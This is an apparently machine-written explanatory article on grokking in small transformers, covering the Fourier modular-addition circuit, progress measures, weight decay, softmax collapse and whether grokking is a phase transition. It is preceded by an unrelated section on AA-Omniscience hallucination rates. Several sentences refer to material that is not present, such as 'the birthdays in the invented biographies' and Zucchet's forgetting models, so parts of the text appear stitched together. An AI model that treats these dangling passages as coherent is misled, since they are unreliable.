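Differences in abstention have a large effect on published hallucination rates. The revised version of Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, AA-Omniscience, contains 3,000 questions, which each model answers once without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its hallucination rate is still the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. On Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives the more precise figure but incorrectly describes it as how often the model hallucinates on factual questions. Voss also reports that Carbon has an accuracy of at least 45%, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of all questions (4.2% of the remaining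 55%).

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it does not get right, is therefore about 57%. A much smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, has a rate of only 8%, probably because it declines most of the questions it cannot answer.

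Released models have improved quickly on this benchmark. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above 0, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. The top score is now 67, even though the revised version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

This progress may not come from longer training alone, because a newer model may also have more parameters, different training data or a different reward for abstaining. Scores also vary with the amount of reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79%, 78% and 77% at its three highest reasoning settings, with the same training time. Measuring the effect of training time would require comparing checkpoints from a single run, with the same prompt, reasoning budget and rule for when to abstain.

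## How a small transformer groks modular addition

Researchers have worked out almost the entire computation that a trained transformer performs on one small arithmetic task, modular addition. They can therefore track the rule as it forms inside the network, even while the test score stays flat.

### Addition on a clock

Modular addition works like the hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and the clock starts again after 12. In symbols, (9 + 5) mod 12 = 2. Most of the experiments use a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, which gives 113² = 12,769 possible addition problems. Researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 6 comes after 5.

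Power and colleagues discovered grokking on tables of this kind. In their division run, the network trained on half the table, and its accuracy on the withheld half hardly rose above chance for the first 100,000 steps. Its loss on the withheld equations increased between about step 100 and step 100,000.

The network took much longer to generalise when it had less training data. On a table of permutations (reorderings of five objects), when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data increased the median learning time by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes learning take five to eight times as long. The network never generalised on some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where it only memorised its training equations even when it trained on 95% of the table.

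### Adding by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113, or about 3,800 examples. It soon fitted these, and it generalised to the others after about 10,000 epochs. The researchers then examined its weights and found that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

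1. The embedding represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the frequency k is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these values using two trigonometric identities:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score

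   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. For 9 + 5, the 9 is at 270 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1, and the 5 is at 150 degrees, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with these values is 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. Candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

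With 113 possible answers, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores from five "key frequencies", which in this run were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the result if all five have equal weight.

| Candidate answer | Score from k = 14 alone | Sum of all five scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| Too high by 1 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
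| Too high by 8 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| Too high by 16 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

An answer that is wrong by 8 is only 0.002 behind at frequency 14, but 3.6 behind in the sum.

Several tests support this description. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues deleted all other frequencies from the scores, the loss fell by 70%, so those frequencies were mostly noise. When they instead removed the ten directions in the feed-forward layer's output that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

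Four more runs with different random starting weights produced the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between runs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies in simpler two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of a network come to dominate because of favourable starting weights. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), different training settings can produce different mechanisms, and networks without attention use many more frequencies than transformers. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the idea from rotations to other operations, including permutations, but later researchers have disputed some of their findings.

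### What happens before the jump

Knowing the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. They wrote the network's scores for all the sums as a mixture of waves of different frequencies and calculated two progress measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the waves of the final algorithm remain. It falls as the rule becomes able to solve the task by itself.
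- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums after removing the key frequencies. It is low while the network answers these sums from memory, and rises as its answers come to depend on the rule.

These measures divide the run into three phases.

| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0 to 1,400 | 1,400 to 9,400 | 9,400 to 14,000 |
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
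| Test loss | High | Flat and high | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Sum of squared weights | – | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |

The rule thus begins to form thousands of epochs before test accuracy improves. Until then, the memorised solution interferes with it on unseen sums. Suppose that on one such sum the rule gives the right answer a score of 5, while the memorised solution gives a wrong answer a score of 8. Over the next few thousand epochs, the first score steadily rises to 7 and the second falls to 6. The network's answer changes from wrong to right when the scores cross. If this happens on most sums at about the same time, test accuracy jumps even though the rule and the memorised solution both change gradually.

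The restricted loss falls faster once grokking begins, and the weights concentrate on a few frequencies most rapidly during cleanup. The measures depend on the key frequencies of the finished network, so they can be used to explain the jump afterwards but not to predict when it will happen. They also do not settle whether grokking is a phase transition.

### A ring in the embeddings

Restricted and excluded loss are based on the assumption that waves are the right way to describe the network. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, looked for circular structure without this assumption. They treated each number's embedding as a point in space and used persistent homology, which detects shapes by connecting points within a certain distance of each other and gradually increasing that distance.

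On a clock face with a radius of 1, each of the 12 hour marks connects to its neighbours at a distance of 0.52, and a loop appears. At 1.73, connections across the face fill the loop in. The loop's persistence is the difference, 1.21. A random cloud of points also contains loops, but they fill in soon after they appear.

Tang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197. For 197, the persistence of the most prominent loop stayed near 0.08 during memorisation, then rose to 0.20–0.25 as the network generalised. The same happened with the other two primes and in networks without attention. When the researchers shuffled up to 10% of the training labels as a control, the transformers still grokked and the loop still appeared. With 20% or more shuffled, the transformers did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and the link between the loop and accuracy largely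 disappeared. The loop therefore accompanies generalisation and does not come from long training alone.

In the transformers, the embedding's shape changed about 1,000 steps after the accuracy did. The circuit could still have formed early, as it did in Nanda and colleagues' run, because persistent homology measures the whole embedding, where leftovers from memorisation can obscure a ring until cleanup removes them. The lag is also only two checkpoints long, since Tang and colleagues saved the weights every 500 steps.

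*Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ring in a 48-layer transformer that learned subtraction modulo 97. Its embeddings formed a disordered cloud after 1,000 steps and a ring after 100,000.

### Why weight decay favours the rule

The network already answers its training sums correctly after the first phase, so something other than training accuracy must lead it to the rule. Many explanations rely on weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each training step. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks without weight decay or any other regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting), the networks did not grok and the excluded loss never rose.

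*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains the delay in terms of the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Plotted against the norm, training loss is typically L-shaped and test loss U-shaped. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data but generalise poorly until its norm shrinks into the range where test loss is low. This account does not explain much about how a rule and a memorised solution compete.

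Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, analyse that competition. Training with weight decay minimises approximately

cross-entropy loss + (α / 2) · (weight norm)²

where α sets the strength of weight decay. The first term rewards larger scores for correct answers, and the second penalises the weights needed to produce them. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with a smaller norm. Once both circuits exist, the total can keep falling by shifting weight from the less efficient one to the more efficient one.

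On this account, grokking requires a rule that generalises, is more efficient than memorising and takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables whose strengths change during training. Test loss fell after a delay when all three conditions were met. It never fell when they made the rule less efficient, and it fell without a delay when both tables strengthened at the same speed.

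### The critical amount of data

The rule becomes more efficient than memorising once there is enough training data, because memorising another sum takes additional weight, while the rule already covers it. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size.

To measure the norm that memorising alone requires, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which, like the birthdays in the invented biographies, follow no rule. As the dataset grew, these networks needed a larger norm to produce the same scores, whereas networks that used only the rule needed the same norm at every dataset size.

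The theory also led to the new prediction that a network that has grokked should return to memorising if it continues training on fewer sums than the critical number, because memorising is then more efficient. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they generalised, then continued on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. Some networks trained on 800 to 1,000 sums ended at about 70%. The strength of weight decay did not change where the drop occurred, as the theory predicts. Zucchet and colleagues' models forgot people they had learned about earlier while learning about new ones, whereas Varma and colleagues only removed examples.

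Near the critical size, a network might also end up with a mixture of the two solutions. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums, at least six ended with partial generalisation, including one with 83% test accuracy. Another network stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs before reaching 100%.

These results also show that the critical size is not fixed. Networks trained from scratch needed about 2,000 sums to reach 70% accuracy, while ungrokking networks kept that accuracy with half as many or fewer. Varma and colleagues therefore call the concept oversimplified. Their explanation also has a larger gap, because Power and colleagues' division run grokked without any weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may similarly tend toward efficient solutions.

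### Numerical errors that stop learning

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, argue that weight decay matters mainly because it counteracts a problem in the training calculation. A network turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

p(c) = e^(score of c) / Σ e^(score of each answer)

Once a network fits its training data, it can lower its loss just by scaling up its weights, which Prieto and colleagues call naïve loss minimisation. For example, if the right answer to every training sum has a score of 5 and the other 112 answers have a score of 0, the loss is 0.56. Doubling all the scores lowers the loss to 0.005 without changing any answers. In the output layers of their networks, the similarity between the actual updates and the direction that scales up the weights rose as high as 0.9, where 1 means identical directions.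 Such updates do little to help the network learn the rule, which explains the delay.

Scaling can also stop learning entirely. If the right answer's score reaches 25 while the others stay at 0, each wrong answer is about 10⁻¹¹ times as likely as the right one. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 plus a number that small to exactly 1, so the computed loss and the gradient on the right answer's score are both zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

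In their experiments without weight decay, networks stopped improving on the test set when collapse began. Higher numerical precision delayed the collapse and allowed more progress, while lower precision made it start earlier. With small datasets, it began before test accuracy improved. This could explain why Power and colleagues' network, which trained on half the table, grokked without weight decay, while networks with less data usually do not.

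The researchers then tested two remedies. StableMax replaces the exponential e^x with a function that grows much more slowly,

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1 / (1 − x) if x < 0

When trained on 40% of the sums modulo 113 without weight decay, a network using the normal softmax stayed at chance on the test set, but one using StableMax grokked. The StableMax network's weight norm rose substantially as it grokked, so grokking does not require the norm to shrink.

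The second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of each update that only scales the weights. If g is the gradient and θ is the vector of all weights, training uses

g − (θ · g / θ · θ) θ

This removed the delay. In one experiment, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. Weight decay also opposes growth in the same scaling direction, but at first scaling reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty, so generalisation still comes late.

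Prieto and colleagues' results conflict with the claim that the weight norm must fall, but less with the efficiency explanation. Earlier theory they cite shows that gradient descent can keep widening the gap between right and wrong scores, relative to the weight norm, even after the network has fitted every training example. This is close to efficiency in Varma and colleagues' sense, and it doesn't require weight decay. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites a proof that the wave-based solution has the largest such gap. The preference for efficient solutions could therefore explain why the network ends up using the rule, while scaling and softmax collapse explain why it does so late or not at all. Prieto and colleagues leave open why accuracy changes so suddenly.

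### A delay caused by attention

Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, attribute the delay to attention. To add a and b, a transformer has to draw on both numbers instead of on the plus sign or another irrelevant token. If two sums differ only in b, the vectors that attention produces for them differ by at most α · Δ, where α is the attention on b and Δ is a limit on how far b's vector can stand out from the others. If the feed-forward layers can magnify that difference by at most L, and the two answers need scores that differ by c, then

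α ≥ c / (L · Δ)

With too little attention on b, the network cannot distinguish the sums unless its feed-forward layers are very sensitive to small differences, as they are when they memorise. Hidajat and colleagues describe four phases:

1. The feed-forward layers memorise the training sums before attention has settled on the right tokens.
2. The loss is now close to zero, so attention receives almost no gradient and stops improving. The upper limit on this gradient is proportional to the square root of the loss, so it becomes 100 times smaller when the loss becomes 10,000 times smaller.
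3. Weight decay weakens the memorised solution until the training loss rises slightly. The gradient returns and attention moves to a and b.
4. Attention passes the threshold and test accuracy jumps.

The second phase lasts roughly

(2 / λ) · ln(norm after memorising / largest norm that allows generalisation)

where λ is the rate of weight decay. Half as much weight decay would double the wait. Hidajat and colleagues present this as a minimum, but their assumption about the optimiser does not limit how fast the weights can shrink, so the formula is safer as an estimate of how the delay scales.

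Experiments on addition modulo 113 show that generalisation depends on both attention and the weight norm. Test accuracy stayed at chance when the norm was in the right range but attention was forced onto irrelevant tokens. With ideal attention but no control of the norm, the network generalised only partly. It generalised fully only when both were controlled. Adding a penalty that pushed attention toward the operands a and b made grokking happen earlier, although this requires knowing in advance which tokens matter.

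The second phase is hard to reconcile fully with Nanda and colleagues' measurements, in which the rule grows throughout the plateau. Both could be right if the embeddings and feed-forward layers develop waves while the attention layers are stalled. Stalled attention layers also can't be the general cause of the delay, because Prieto's and Tang's groups both observed grokking in networks without attention layers.

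## Whether grokking is a phase transition

Researchers often call grokking a phase transition because test accuracy stays low for a long time and then rises quickly. The term has a stricter definition in physics, and one steep curve is not enough to satisfy it.

### Freezing water and cooling iron

Physicists describe a phase transition with two quantities. The control parameter is what the experimenter varies, such as temperature. The order parameter is a measured quantity that is low in one state and high in the other. For water it could be how regularly the molecules are arranged, and for a magnet it is the magnetisation.

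In a first-order transition such as freezing, the order parameter jumps. Water is liquid just above 0 °C, ice is the stable state just below, and the two can coexist at 0 °C. Very pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C until a first crystal forms. Iron becomes magnetic through a continuous transition. As it cools through about 770 °C, its magnetisation grows from zero without a jump, but the curve has a sharp corner at that temperature. Butter softens gradually over a range of temperatures, with neither a jump nor a corner, which physicists call a smooth crossover.

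Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large system has a perfect jump or corner. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain why size matters. The laws for individual particles are smooth, but the odds between two states of the whole system depend exponentially on the number of particles. In simplified form,

odds of the ordered state = e^(N · s)

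where N is the number of particles and s is the ordered state's advantage per particle. Suppose cooling raises s smoothly from −0.01 to 0.01. With 100 particles, the probability of the ordered state rises from 27% to 73%. With 10,000 particles, it rises from almost 0 to almost 1. In a smooth crossover, by contrast, the curve stops getting steeper once the system is large enough.

A strict test therefore has to compare systems of different sizes. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) report a transition in a 3.6-million-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare, based on several word statistics that shift together as its output changes from fragments to words. Because they tested only one model size, their results can't show whether the shift would sharpen in larger models. They also cite a review's warning that networks train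 far from thermodynamic equilibrium, so "phase transition" is often a metaphor.

### A test across different clock sizes

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison for modular addition. It uses p, the number of hours on the clock, as the system size. A larger p enlarges the task but leaves the network's design almost unchanged, whereas a wider or deeper network would be a different model. The control parameter is the training fraction, the share of the p² possible sums that the network trains on.

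Their order parameter measures how far the network's activations concentrate in a few directions. They ran each trained network on up to 7,600 sums that it had not seen and calculated how much the activations varied along each of 128 perpendicular directions. The order parameter is

m = ln(variance in the top five directions / variance in all the others)

The value of m is 0 if the top five directions hold half the variance, 2.2 if they hold 90% and 4.6 if they hold 99%. A network that adds by rotating around circles needs only a few directions for its sines and cosines, so m should be high once the network has learned the rule. The cutoff of five is a practical choice. Three directions gave similar results and ten gave weaker ones. However, a rule with five frequencies, like the one in Nanda and colleagues' main run, uses ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency.

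As p grew, m rose from low to high over a narrower range of training fractions. To find out whether the curves for different p shared one boundary, Bi and colleagues used a statistic called the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets stand for an average over many copies of the system. A magnet shows how it works. Well below the transition temperature, every copy has about the same strength of magnetisation, so ⟨m⁴⟩ equals ⟨m²⟩² and U is 2/3. Well above it, the magnetisation fluctuates around zero in a bell curve and U is 0. Larger magnets switch between these values over a narrower range of temperatures, so their curves cross those of smaller magnets. All the crossings lie near one temperature, which marks the transition. A smooth crossover has no such shared crossing point.

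For the networks, the copies were 50 runs with different random seeds. The values 2/3 and 0 do not have their usual meaning here because this m does not fluctuate symmetrically around zero. A shared crossing still indicates a common boundary, however. The first analysis covered a wide range of training fractions, and a repeat near the boundary used larger primes.

| | First sweep | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
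| Values of p | 13 primes, 53 to 251 | 6 primes, 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Runs | 6,500 | 3,300 |
| Estimated boundary | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| ΔAIC against a smooth crossover | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The crossings did not drift significantly with p in either sweep, but their exact position depends on the analysis. Two curves can cross more than once, and Bi and colleagues kept only the crossings on what they call the dominant branch. Their original analysis of the first sweep put the boundary at 0.411 instead of 0.390. The same analysis gave 0.465 for subtraction and 0.431 for multiplication.

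### Growth or saturation

For each p, the variation in m between seeds peaks at some training fraction. The ΔAIC row compares two accounts of how that peak changes with p. In a true transition it keeps growing as a power law, while in a smooth crossover it levels off. Bi and colleagues fitted both curves and compared them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores a fit by its error and its number of adjustable constants. Both curves have two constants, so only their errors affect the comparison. If each fit has one point per prime, a ΔAIC of 11.4 means that the levelling-off curve had 2.4 times the squared error of the power law, and 16.8 means about 16 times.

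This is good evidence against the particular crossover curve they tested, 1 − e^(−bp). That curve rises in proportion to p at first and then flattens, so it cannot fit a peak that grows faster than p, even if the peak levels off later. An S-shaped crossover might fit better. The largest p is also only 7.5 times the smallest, so the peak could still level off at larger p.

Whether the transition is continuous or first-order remains open. Results from the first sweep leaned toward a continuous transition. In the follow-up, U became negative for the two largest primes, which can happen when most runs have a low m and a few have a much higher one. That would fit a first-order transition, in which runs near the boundary should split into two groups, much as liquid water and ice coexist at the freezing point. Bi and colleagues found only one peak in the distribution of m. But in one of their checks,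 they looked for a gap with similar numbers of runs on each side, so that check could have missed a small second group.

### The end state and the jump over time

Bi and colleagues varied the training fraction and measured m near the end of training, averaged over about 1,000 steps. Their boundary separates training fractions that lead to different end states. It does not show that the jump during a single run is a phase transition.

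Ice is the stable state of water at −5 °C, but a sample of pure water can stay liquid at that temperature for an hour and then freeze within seconds. Knowing the freezing point is not enough to predict when the first crystal will form. Similarly, a training fraction of 0.5 may favour the rule without determining how long the network memorises first. A more direct test would train networks with several values of p and check whether the jump takes up a smaller share of the run as p increases.

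The end states may not be final either, because training stopped after at most 40,000 steps. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained 16 networks on 30% of the sums modulo 113. Eleven generalised, all between epochs 28,000 and 38,000, and the other five had not generalised by epoch 40,000. If training had stopped at epoch 25,000, all 16 would have appeared to memorise permanently.

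Bi and colleagues' limit of 40,000 steps was also tighter for larger values of p. At a training fraction of 0.4, it allowed more than 10,000 passes through the training sums when p was 53, but only about 320 when p was 397. Power and colleagues found that learning time rises steeply as the training data shrinks, so a time limit alone could produce a fairly sharp boundary. Longer runs near a fraction of 0.4 would show whether the boundary moves.

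### First-order theory

Several theories also describe what separates memorising from generalising. Rubin and colleagues analysed two-layer networks trained with random noise until their statistics stop changing. In this theory, a neuron either ignores a given feature of the task or aligns its weights with it. With little data, all neurons ignore the feature. With more data, some align with it, and with enough data, all do. Reducing the noise has a similar effect to adding data.

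The mixed phase resembles vapour condensing in a closed container. As the container shrinks, droplets form and lower the pressure, so the remaining vapour does not condense all at once. In the network, each neuron that aligns with the feature reduces the remaining error, which weakens the push on the other neurons to align.

To test the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes to learn a function with a linear part and a smaller cubic part. The networks began to learn the cubic part when the noise variance fell below about 0.18. When the researchers increased the width, the number of inputs and the amount of data together, this onset became sharper, as the strict definition of a phase transition requires.

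The results for modular addition come from solving the theory's equations numerically, not from training networks. With p = 401, the mixed phase lasted from a noise variance of about 0.227 down to 0.175, and the error fell by about 30% within it. The theory does not cover the delay in grokking, because it describes networks that have already reached equilibrium. It also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance. It is therefore better evidence for a threshold in feature learning than for an explanation of late generalisation.

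### Glass and slow relaxation

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) focus on the delay before generalisation. They treat a network's weights as the moving parts of a physical system and its training loss as the system's energy. A liquid that cools too quickly becomes a glass, with its molecules stuck in a disordered arrangement. They argue that training similarly lowers the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in a memorising solution, and that it generalises as it slowly relaxes toward a more stable state.

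*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), which builds on this account, measures a much larger volume of weight space for generalising solutions than for memorising ones. The number of accessible states does not collapse between the two, and the training loss keeps falling. A narrow bottleneck would cause such a collapse, so the result is evidence against that kind of barrier. Ordinary training still stays among the memorising solutions for a long time, even though a route out exists.

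The summary of a 2026 physics talk, also titled *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, describes an optimiser, WanD, that removes the delay and finds generalising solutions with a large weight norm. This agrees with Prieto and colleagues' finding that grokking does not require the norm to shrink.

Bi and colleagues think a finite-size transition explains their shared boundary better than a general slowdown does. The two accounts can both be true, because the transition concerns which end state is favored at a given training fraction, while the slowdown concerns how a network gets there. Similarly, a liquid with a sharp freezing point can still turn into a glass if it cools too fast.

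### Escape with the help of noise

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that a barrier does hold the network back and that random fluctuations eventually carry it across. The fluctuations come from calculating each update on a small random batch of data. Their strength acts like a temperature T, proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The average waiting time τ should then follow the Arrhenius law, which chemists use for reaction rates:

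ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE / T

where ΔE is the height of the barrier and τ₀ is the waiting time without one. If the barrier makes the wait 100 times longer, halving the temperature makes it 10,000 times longer.

Ersoy and Wiesner tested this by training three-layer linear networks with 170 weights to learn two features. From a random start, a network learned both in about ten epochs. When they started it from weights that captured only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then suddenly learned the other. They repeated the experiment with learning rates that differed by up to a factor of ten, and the Arrhenius law fitted the waiting times with an R² of 0.991.

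The experiment shows that noise can cause a long wait followed by a jump. But the researchers deliberately placed the networks in the trap, and a linear network cannot memorise noisy examples the way a transformer memorises sums. In one variant with only 25 training examples, test error did stay above training error for about 1,500 epochs before falling.

The mechanism is harder to apply to Nanda and colleagues' network. They trained it on all its sums at every step, so there was no batch noise to carry it over a barrier. The rule also grew steadily throughout the plateau, whereas a network that needs a chance fluctuation to cross a barrier should change little until it crosses.

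### A change in the gradients

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, looks for the transition in the gradients, the signals that tell each weight how to change. In the study's procedure, any weight with an unusually large gradient passes part of it on to neighbouring weights in an artificial graph. This can push the neighbours over the threshold too and start an avalanche. The largest avalanche grows with the number of weights N as

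largest avalanche ∝ N^D

D was about 0.90 before the jump in accuracy and about 1.20 after it. In a network with ten times as many weights, the largest avalanche would therefore be 8 times as large before the jump and 16 times as large after it. Random gradients with no correlations gave a D of 0.99.

Wang compared eight network sizes, from 81 to 2,001 weights. The main task was XOR, which has only four possible inputs, and the networks were trained and tested on the same four. The jump is therefore sudden learning rather than a move from memorising to generalising. Wang reports the same change in D in a transformer that groks modular addition, but leaves the details to a companion study. D rose continuously during training, so its values before and after do not by themselves show that the change was abrupt.

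### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, ranks solutions by how much room there is around them in weight space. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, applied it to modular addition. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, and apart from a logarithmic factor,

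V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y. If the loss is x² + y², the region within ε of the minimum is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² alone, y makes no difference and the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the strip only by a factor of 10. A low λ thus means that many changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

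For n training examples with average loss L, the theory compares solutions by their free energy,

F ≈ n · L + λ · ln n

In Bayesian statistics, a solution with lower free energy is more probable. If two solutions fit 1,000 examples equally well and their coefficients differ by 10, their free energies differ by 69, which makes the one with the lower λ overwhelmingly more probable. If one has a lower loss and the other a lower λ, the preferred solution can switch abruptly at a critical n, which is a first-order transition in the amount of data. The formula does not include training time, and Cullen and colleagues state that it ranks solutions but does not predict when a network moves between them.

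They then measured λ while training two-layer networks on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. λ, estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on withheld sums rose. It kept falling for a while after accuracy levelled off. This fits a move from a more complex memorising solution to a simpler generalising one. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in a different measure of network complexity.

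The evidence for the fall comes from the measurements, because the formulas that Cullen and colleagues derived do not explain it. For p = 53 and a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, the formulas give a coefficient of at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for a typical generalising one, which would imply a rise. However, the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as fixed. A trained network can also have a lower coefficient than the typical value.

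Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy can predict the delay before grokking through a law like the Arrhenius equation. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The time they took was weakly related to the change in free energy, in the predicted direction. On a second task, the direction of the relationship depended on how the analysis identified transitions. A weak result is unsurprising because the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, and Lakkapragada measured only the difference in free energy between them.

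### Comparing independently trained networks

Most of these accounts follow one network at a time. Opus and Lu instead examined how similar independently trained networks are to each other before and after grokking. Physicists make such comparisons for disordered magnets called spin glasses, where separate copies can settle into several distinct families of states. If grokking networks did the same, the distribution of similarity scores across all pairs might have several peaks.

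The result, published in September 2026, was "undetermined" under the study's preregistered rules, though it can be misread as a finding of no change. A dip test for several peaks did not detect a difference, but in a later simulation the test had no power to detect differences of the size the researchers considered. There was also an error in how the networks were aligned. The order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so the researchers had to reorder each network's units to match another's before comparing weights. Their program moved the weights but not the biases (constants added to each unit), which changed what the network computed.

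The spread of the similarity scores did increase about 5.6 times across the transition, but this measurement depends on the same faulty matching. Opus and Lu therefore provide no reliable evidence for or against a spin-glass transition.

### When the metric creates the jump

A jump can also come from the way researchers score a model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), made this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. If a model gets each token right with probability q, and the answer has L tokens that must all be right, then

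accuracy ≈ q^L

assuming that errors on different tokens are independent. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while accuracy stays close to zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this contrast, because a model with 0.1% accuracy has a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test and appearing to have no ability.

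Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

Other researchers have found thresholds and discontinuities that persist when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Scores began to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold, even when measured by the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also argues that discontinuities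 remain in some tasks, including modular arithmetic. Neither paper establishes a phase transition in the strict sense, since improvement can start at a threshold and then proceed gradually.

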